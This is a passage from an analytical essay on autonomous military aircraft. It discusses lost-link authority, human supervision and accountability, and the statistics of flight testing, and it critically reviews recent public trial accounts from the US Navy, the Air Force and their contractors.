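The formula is probably too generous during a battle because it treats changes on the ground as unrelated to the state of the link. Interference often begins because of events on the ground, such as an attack that sends friendly troops into the valley, so a lost link is a sign that the old permission may no longer fit. Advocates of delegation can shorten the expiry times as soon as the link fails, though this gives up some of the freedom they wanted the aircraft to have. Their case is strong for rerouting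 and reconnaissance, where an outdated permission usually wastes only fuel, but much weaker for the use of force.

### Withholding force when contact is lost

A second position would let the aircraft keep flying, watching and storing pictures after losing contact, but not start any attack. The 2012 rule on semi-autonomous weapons was similar, allowing attacks only on targets that an operator had already selected. A stricter version would cancel those attacks as well, because an enemy lorry may have changed hands or be next to a school bus by the time the aircraft arrives.

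If an enemy learns that American aircraft never attack without a link, it can protect its vehicles by interfering with the link as effectively as by shooting the aircraft down, and probably at lower cost. The more consistently the aircraft follow this rule, the more the enemy gains from breaking their links. The harm is greater if the whole fleet goes home, as many preset lost-link procedures require, because the commander then loses her pictures too.

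Broad delegation also gives an enemy an opening, as Gallego's concern about manipulation suggests. The enemy can try to deceive the software into attacking the wrong thing instead of blocking the link. An aircraft that holds back may miss a chance to attack, but a crewed aircraft or a later flight may get another. An attack on friendly troops or civilians cannot be undone. Withholding new attacks is therefore the better rule for most missions, even though an enemy can exploit it.

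The exception is defence against an attack already under way, such as a missile approaching a ship, where waiting can also lead to deaths. American policy already exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review in such cases. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment rather than people, but these can still shoot down a friendly aircraft by mistake and kill the people aboard.

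### Keeping a tether

A third group wants to preserve some human supervision throughout the mission. Jack Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, contends that the preference for a human on the loop is "more than a normative one", meaning more than a moral preference. There is a sound practical case for that view, because the operator may have heard that the convoy has left early, or may recognise a trick that the software has never encountered. She can also move the aircraft to a more valuable task. Supervision could therefore make the aircraft more effective, as well as making it easier to hold people accountable for what it does.

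However, a tether is only as reliable as its link, and armed forces that depend on one may neglect the software their aircraft need when the link fails. A tether also rules out radio silence, and an operator with too many aircraft to follow may supervise them in name only.

An operator can order an aircraft to stop even when the link is too weak for video, and can base that order on news from elsewhere, such as a ceasefire. To approve an attack, she needs to see what the aircraft has found, which may require a clear picture. Designers could therefore let her order a stop for as long as any message gets through, but withdraw her power to approve attacks once she can no longer see enough to judge. Letting her approve an attack on a target she cannot see would formally keep a human in the loop but add very little judgment.

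These arrangements can be combined in one aircraft. It could have broad permission to reroute, shorter-lived permission to share unconfirmed reports, and no permission to begin an attack while out of contact. An operator could stop it whenever a message gets through. The remaining dispute is mainly about the use of force and how much military advantage a country should give up to avoid acting on information that nobody has recently checked.

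### Who answers for the decision

Mission command works partly because an officer who acts on his own judgment is answerable for the choice. His commander can ask what he saw and why he thought his choice served her intent, then praise, retrain or remove him. Software cannot bear responsibility in that way. When it misinterprets her intent, the people who wrote the instructions, approved the system and sent out the aircraft must answer for the result.

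The directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and comply with the law of war. The White House memorandum makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that clause concerns free speech, surveillance, privacy and other civil liberties, not the use of force. Neither text explains how to divide responsibility when several people have each made a reasonable decision.

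Suppose an aircraft out of contact with its operator reports a friendly lorry as hostile, and another unit fires on the lorry. The commander had allowed the aircraft to share reports without confirmation. A planner had set the permission to last an hour, and an engineer had set the confidence threshold at which the software labels a vehicle. An operator in the firing unit trusted the label. Each of them might have acted sensibly on what they knew, but investigators looking for one culprit could blame the operator in the firing unit merely because she acted last.

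Investigators would need to know which permission the aircraft was using, when that permission expired, what the sensors had recorded and which other actions the software had rejected. The directive requires designers to use technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but a record kept only on board would be lost with the aircraft. The aircraft could send short summaries of the record to another aircraft while any link still works, though not during radio silence.

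The commander also has to know what she is approving. If she signs the sentence about lorries and the convoy but the aircraft follows a planner's rules about 5 km, two passes and 11:30, she has not really approved the instructions that will govern the flight. She needs to see those rules in plain language, with a few examples of what the aircraft would do under them, though a busy headquarters may not have time for this. Otherwise, she could be held responsible for a decision she did not know she had delegated.

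## What tests and flight trials show

Running a few awkward cases before take-off shows a commander how the software applies her rules to foreseen events. Before letting the aircraft act alone, she also needs evidence of how it handles events that nobody foresaw. This evidence is hard to get because testers can stage only events they have imagined. At most, they can stage events that the software's developers did not imagine.

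### Flying on a computer first

Simulation is the cheapest method of testing. Engineers can break the command link at every minute of a three-hour flight, in calm air and in storms, without risking an aircraft. They can also create conditions that no test range can provide. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses weapons independently of the programmes that buy them, says a simulator made adequate tests of the F-35 fighter possible. It let crews fly scenarios with dense enemy defences that they could not have flown in the open air.

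A simulator contains only the effects its builders included. Captain Christopher Putre, who leads the US Navy's Pacific test wing, warns in Seapower's *EXERCISE Gray Flag* (2026) that simulations model the links between aircraft as working the way they were designed to. They can therefore miss problems that appear only when aircraft exchange data in flight. For example, a simulated radio might deliver every message after half a second, while a real one might lose eight in a row because the aircraft has banked and its wing is blocking the antenna.

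Engineers can close part of that gap with hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which they connect the real flight computer or radio to simulated surroundings. The wind, terrain and threats still come from a model, but the test can show, for example, that a planner that takes 0.2 seconds on a desktop computer takes 3 seconds on the aircraft's computer. Two American defence companies tested their combined software this way before flying it, according to *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026).

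### Causing faults and hunting for failures

In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and measure the response. They might cut the power to a receiver, freeze the airspeed reading or, like Zhou and colleagues, push a stick into a propeller. Because they know exactly when the fault began, they can time how long the software takes to detect it and recover.

In their work on autonomous ships, Gorman and Payne distinguish a disturbance from the disruption, or loss of capability, it may cause. They propose measuring how much less often a disturbance leads to a disruption (prevention), how much capability remains at the lowest point (response), and how much returns and how quickly (recovery). Testers can measure all three by injecting the same fault repeatedly with the protective software on and then off.

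Fault injection covers only the faults on the testers' list, and injected faults are often simpler than real ones. Cutting a receiver's power breaks the link completely, which a lost-link timer detects easily. A loose connector might instead make the link intermittent, which the timer would miss.

Testers can also use a program to search for failures. Suppose the software fails only when a strong tailwind, a heavy load and a broken link coincide during a turn, and this happens in one of every 10,000 simulated cases. A thousand random runs have less than a 10 percent chance of including it. The search program instead uses earlier results to choose each new run. If the aircraft clears a ridge by 80 metres in a light wind and by 30 in a stronger one, the program tries a still stronger wind, then adds weight, and keeps making whichever changes reduce the clearance.

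The search gives engineers examples to fix, but they can't calculate a failure rate from its results because the search program selected the runs for being dangerous. A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove that the software is safe, because some failures occur without a shrinking margin. For example, a program may work perfectly when a counter reads 32,000 but stop when it passes 32,767.

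### Real aircraft and simulated opponents

A live, virtual and constructive test combines real aircraft (live), simulators with people in them (virtual) and computer-generated participants (constructive). The real aircraft flies with real fuel use, gusts and computing delays, but cannot collide with a simulated opponent.

The aircraft's camera and radar cannot detect a simulated opponent, so the software usually receives the opponent's position as a data feed. Unless testers add errors, this feed is steadier and more accurate than camera data gathered through cloud. If the feed comes by radio, testers cannot cut every link without making the opponent disappear. Such a test is therefore good evidence of how the aircraft manoeuvres and coordinates, but weaker evidence of whether it can recognise what is happening or carry on out of contact.

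Large exercises test the links themselves. Gray Flag, which the US Navy holds every year in California, involved more than 750 sorties in September 2026, with 78 aircraft in one event. The sorties covered hundreds of separate test objectives, so the average objective got only a few. DOT&E has also identified gaps in the ability of open-air ranges to test long-range operations that depend on networks.

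### Keeping the surprise secret

An exercise comes closest to testing adaptation when the developers do not know in advance what will change. A separate team might remove a bridge from the scenario, close the return route and cut the communications link, telling only the range's safety staff. The team should write down beforehand what the commander needs to know, rather than which manoeuvre it expects. Otherwise it may mark down an aircraft that provides this information in an unexpected way.

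A surprise tests an aircraft's ability to handle the unexpected only the first time it is used. After the developers learn that the aircraft kept circling the river bank where the bridge was missing, they can write a rule for missing bridges, and the next success shows only that the rule works. Evaluators therefore have to keep inventing new surprises, which takes time and imagination. These may also be too similar to one another to represent the range of surprises in a war.

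### Three divided by the number of flights

Even a perfect series of tests leaves a measurable amount of doubt. If an aircraft fails in a proportion p of flights, and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean series 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in a series of test flights, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of flights. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 30 flights without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. After 300, the limit is about 1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but there are too few flights to show that. One failure in 30 flights would raise the limit to about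 15 percent.

Repeated flights may provide less evidence than the same number of different flights. If testers fly 30 situations ten times each, and the software reacts the same way each time a situation is repeated, they have learned about only 30 situations from 300 flights.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose the software fails only when the aircraft loses both the command link and satellite navigation, and then fails in 20 percent of flights. If one test flight in 50 loses both, the overall failure rate is 0.4 percent, and there is a 30 percent chance that 300 flights would produce no failures. In a battle where half the flights lose both, the failure rate would be 10 percent. To estimate the failure rate when both are lost, testers have to count those flights separately, and 300 test flights would include only about six.

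A software update weakens the evidence further because, strictly, the flight count restarts at zero. Engineers can keep some of the earlier count if they show that the change does not affect the tested behaviour. A team that makes ten flights a week and updates the software monthly gets about 43 flights on each version, enough to put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 7 percent. Freezing the software would allow a longer series but delay fixes for known faults.

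The formula applies only if conditions occur in the same proportions as in the tests, and an opponent who adapts can change those proportions. Suppose the software copes with nine kinds of interference and fails against the tenth. Tests that use all ten equally often give a failure rate of 10 percent, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can use the tenth kind every time and raise the rate to 100 percent.

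### Three recent trials

Public accounts of recent flights rarely include enough numbers for such calculations, but readers can still compare what happened. In December 2025 the US Navy flew two BQM-177As, jet drones it normally uses as practice targets, with Shield AI's Hivemind software controlling them. The Navy's account is NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), and Shield AI (2026) published its own.

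In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight that combined Hivemind with its system for sharing information about radio and radar threats. The software flew on a Green Wolf, an unmanned aircraft equipped for electronic warfare.

The third trial took place on 10 September 2026 as part of Gray Flag, with a General Atomics MQ-20 standing in for a future combat aircraft. AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* and a Military Times article by Ceder (2026) give the Navy's version. Seapower published General Atomics' press release as *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026).

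| | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Two BQM-177As | A Green Wolf and an unstated number of other unmanned aircraft | One MQ-20, with simulated participants |
| Disruption | Two simulated aircraft tried to enter patrol areas | Electromagnetic threats on a test range | A changing scenario, without details |
| Human role | A virtual F/A-18 led the mission and directed both drones | No human input to the rerouting, according to the companies | Planners set roles, timing, authorities and limits, then watched |
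| What changed in flight | The drones manoeuvred to defend their patrol positions | Following aircraft took a route through a safe zone | The software adapted the plan, according to General Atomics |
| Who reported it | The Navy and Shield AI | L3Harris and Shield AI | The Navy and General Atomics |

In the December flights, the drones reacted to moving opponents and coordinated with each other, which takes more than following waypoints. A Navy official called it the service's first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond its remote operator's sight. But the drones had orders to defend certain positions, which simulated aircraft then approached, so dealing with intruders was the task and not a disturbance to it. Neither account mentions a broken link, lost navigation or a failed part.

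Shield AI adds that Hivemind can respond to unexpected conditions and finish a mission without human help, but the flight as described did not test this. NAVAIR also overstates the evidence when it says that testing on stand-in aircraft ensures that the system "can handle real-world conditions". Flying two drones against computer-generated opponents cannot ensure that, though it can help engineers find faults cheaply.

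The July trial comes closest to replanning. One aircraft detected and identified a threat, the system shared the information, and the software rerouted the aircraft behind it. In Gorman and Payne's terms this is prevention, because the rerouting is meant to keep a disturbance from becoming a loss. Measuring the benefit would require a comparison with flights without rerouting, to see how many aircraft entered the dangerous area, but L3Harris doesn't give one.

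The rerouting also depended on a working link between the aircraft. If the same threat had blocked that link, the following aircraft might not have received the warning. The trial is therefore evidence that an aircraft can adapt to a new danger while in contact with others, but not that it can adapt alone.

The September trial dealt with turning a commander's wishes into instructions. The Navy's Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP) system translates a plan into a format that different aircraft can use, so planners do not have to rewrite it for each type. This reduces the chance of leaving out a limit or an expiry time.

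The accounts differ on what happened next. Ceder says staff wrote a plan telling the aircraft what to do and when, sent it, and watched the aircraft carry it out. General Atomics claims that its software understood the commander's intent and used judgment to adapt the plan in real time. Both could be true, but the company does not explain what changed in the scenario or how the new plan differed from the old one, so nobody outside the trial can tell whether the software worked out a new course of action or switched to one that planners had prepared.

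Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Atomics wins Navy CAMP project for AI-driven mission planning and autonomy* lists two military data links and a commercial satellite service among the project's communications. Testers could cut these one at a time and measure how much of the mission the aircraft can still complete. No published account of the September flight mentions such a test.

### A function that works, and a mission that survives

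Each of the three trials showed that a function can work on a real aircraft, and engineers had to solve problems of control, timing and data exchange to do this. To show resilience, they would also have to disrupt the aircraft, use the performance curve to measure how much of the critical function it lost and recovered, and repeat the test often enough to rule out luck.

None of the accounts gives the number of attempts. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. If a team tried five times and announced the best result, that result is even weaker evidence, because software that works 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

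The accounts also don't report failures or interventions. An operator who corrects an aircraft's height twice during a flight has done part of the work, even if the aircraft completes the mission. The reasons for interventions matter as well as the number, because taking over when the aircraft has turned towards the wrong valley is much better evidence of how the software performs than taking over to keep clear of an unrelated aircraft.

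The test reports also give no figures for the severity of the disruption. *Degraded* can describe a link that loses one message in 20 or one that has been down for half an hour. *Autonomous flight of DT25 target drone conducted by Shield AI, Airbus* (Taylor, 2025) describes a drone that tracked a live aircraft over Norway in "both permissive and degraded conditions". Tracking a live aircraft is a harder test of sensing than tracking a simulated one, but the phrase does not specify what the testers degraded or by how much.

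Finally, the tests omit a comparison with remote control. If a human operator would have completed the same mission over the same poor link, the autonomous software added little, except perhaps by freeing the operator for other work. Distinguishing a 90 percent success rate from an 80 percent one would take about 200 flights with each kind of control. Fewer flights are needed when the disruption is severe. If remote control succeeds only 10 percent of the time with the link broken and the software still succeeds 70 percent of the time, a dozen flights with each would probably reveal the difference.

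Companies and armed forces have some reasonable grounds for leaving these figures out. The flights were early demonstrations to check whether the parts worked together, and detailed results could help an enemy. The Navy may hold counts it has not released. However, secrecy does not make a short announcement stronger evidence, and outside readers have to judge the claim on what is public.

Vendors sometimes acknowledge that a test has not established reliability. In June 2026, Shield AI (2026) described a test in Spain with the European manufacturer Destinus as showing a "repeatable" capability, but in the same announcement it left repeatability and reliability to a later evaluation on another aircraft.

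### Collaborative combat aircraft and the crash of April 2026

The published results for American collaborative combat aircraft have similar limits. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Air Force Materiel Command and Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A each fired a missile at a digital target, in tests announced in July and December 2026. These tests are evidence that the aircraft can release a weapon safely. A human oversaw the decision in the July test.

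In several other trials, the software followed a pilot's directions. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) covers the October flight in which an F-22 pilot assigned tasks to the drone. In General Atomics' *GA-ASI and US Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, an F-35 sent an MQ-20 new waypoints and manoeuvres, so the pilot did the adapting.

*Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports what it calls the first fully autonomous flight of a third design. First flights normally check whether an aircraft takes off, handles and lands properly. Software can fly such a test by following a fixed plan, which this report calls automation, however little the ground crew has to do.

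The Air Force has also gone beyond ordinary flight testing with the aircraft. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* describes "several sorties" from Edwards in April that tested how to operate and supply the YFQ-44A under threat. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports a multi-day exercise at Creech with operations spread across different sites. Both bear on resilience, because an aircraft must be refueled and repaired away from its main base to keep flying missions from other sites. They provide much less evidence about decisions made in flight.

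Public statements can conflict about when a test began. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that its two software suppliers had started semi-autonomous flight testing, RTX Collins on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI on the YFQ-44. That same month, Shield AI said it expected to begin flying on the YFQ-44A "in the coming months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. The Air Force may have counted preparatory work as testing, so its announcement alone does not establish that Shield AI's software had flown on the aircraft.

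The most instructive public result is the crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, which injured no one. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

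An autopilot needs those figures because they determine how the aircraft responds. For instance, if the centre of gravity is further back than the software assumes, the same movement of the tail pitches the nose further, and a correction can overshoot. By the company's account, the aircraft failed without enemy action or an unforeseen mission. The failure was in stabilisation, which engineers have the most experience automating, and mission software cannot save an aircraft whose autopilot has lost control.

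Engineers can easily simulate a wrong weight or centre of gravity, but General Atomics has not said publicly whether its engineers did so before the accident. The company changed the software and resumed flying. The changes presumably made the aircraft safer, but they also make earlier successful flights weaker evidence about the new version. About ten weeks after the crash, the Air Force awarded its first production contracts. Calculating a loss rate from the accident would require knowing how many flights the prototypes had made.

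### What auditors and independent testers add

The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 104 expensive weapon programmes. Its individual assessments include two naval drones, the MQ-25 and MQ-4C, but not the collaborative combat aircraft.

More broadly, it found that between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the Pentagon's route for rapid prototyping and fielding with immature technology. It also found that few programmes had tested a complete physical prototype in operational conditions while connecting it to a digital twin, a virtual copy that engineers update with data from the real system. Without that connection, a simulator may keep repeating an error that flight tests have already exposed.

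DOT&E has reported more fully on other equipment. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office's task as providing timely, rigorous and independent evaluations. FlightGlobal reports that, according to DOT&E, a new naval missile succeeded in one of three tests. Three tests are too few to establish much, since the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent, but readers can at least see that two attempts failed.

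The office also compared an electronic warfare pod with the older one it replaces. The new pod performed at least as well against the threats in the tests, but the office judged it unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable. A company announcement about the pod could truthfully have reported a successful flight without mentioning the reliability problem. There appears to be no comparable public record for the mission software of collaborative combat aircraft that reports attempts and failures and compares the software with a pilot using remote control.
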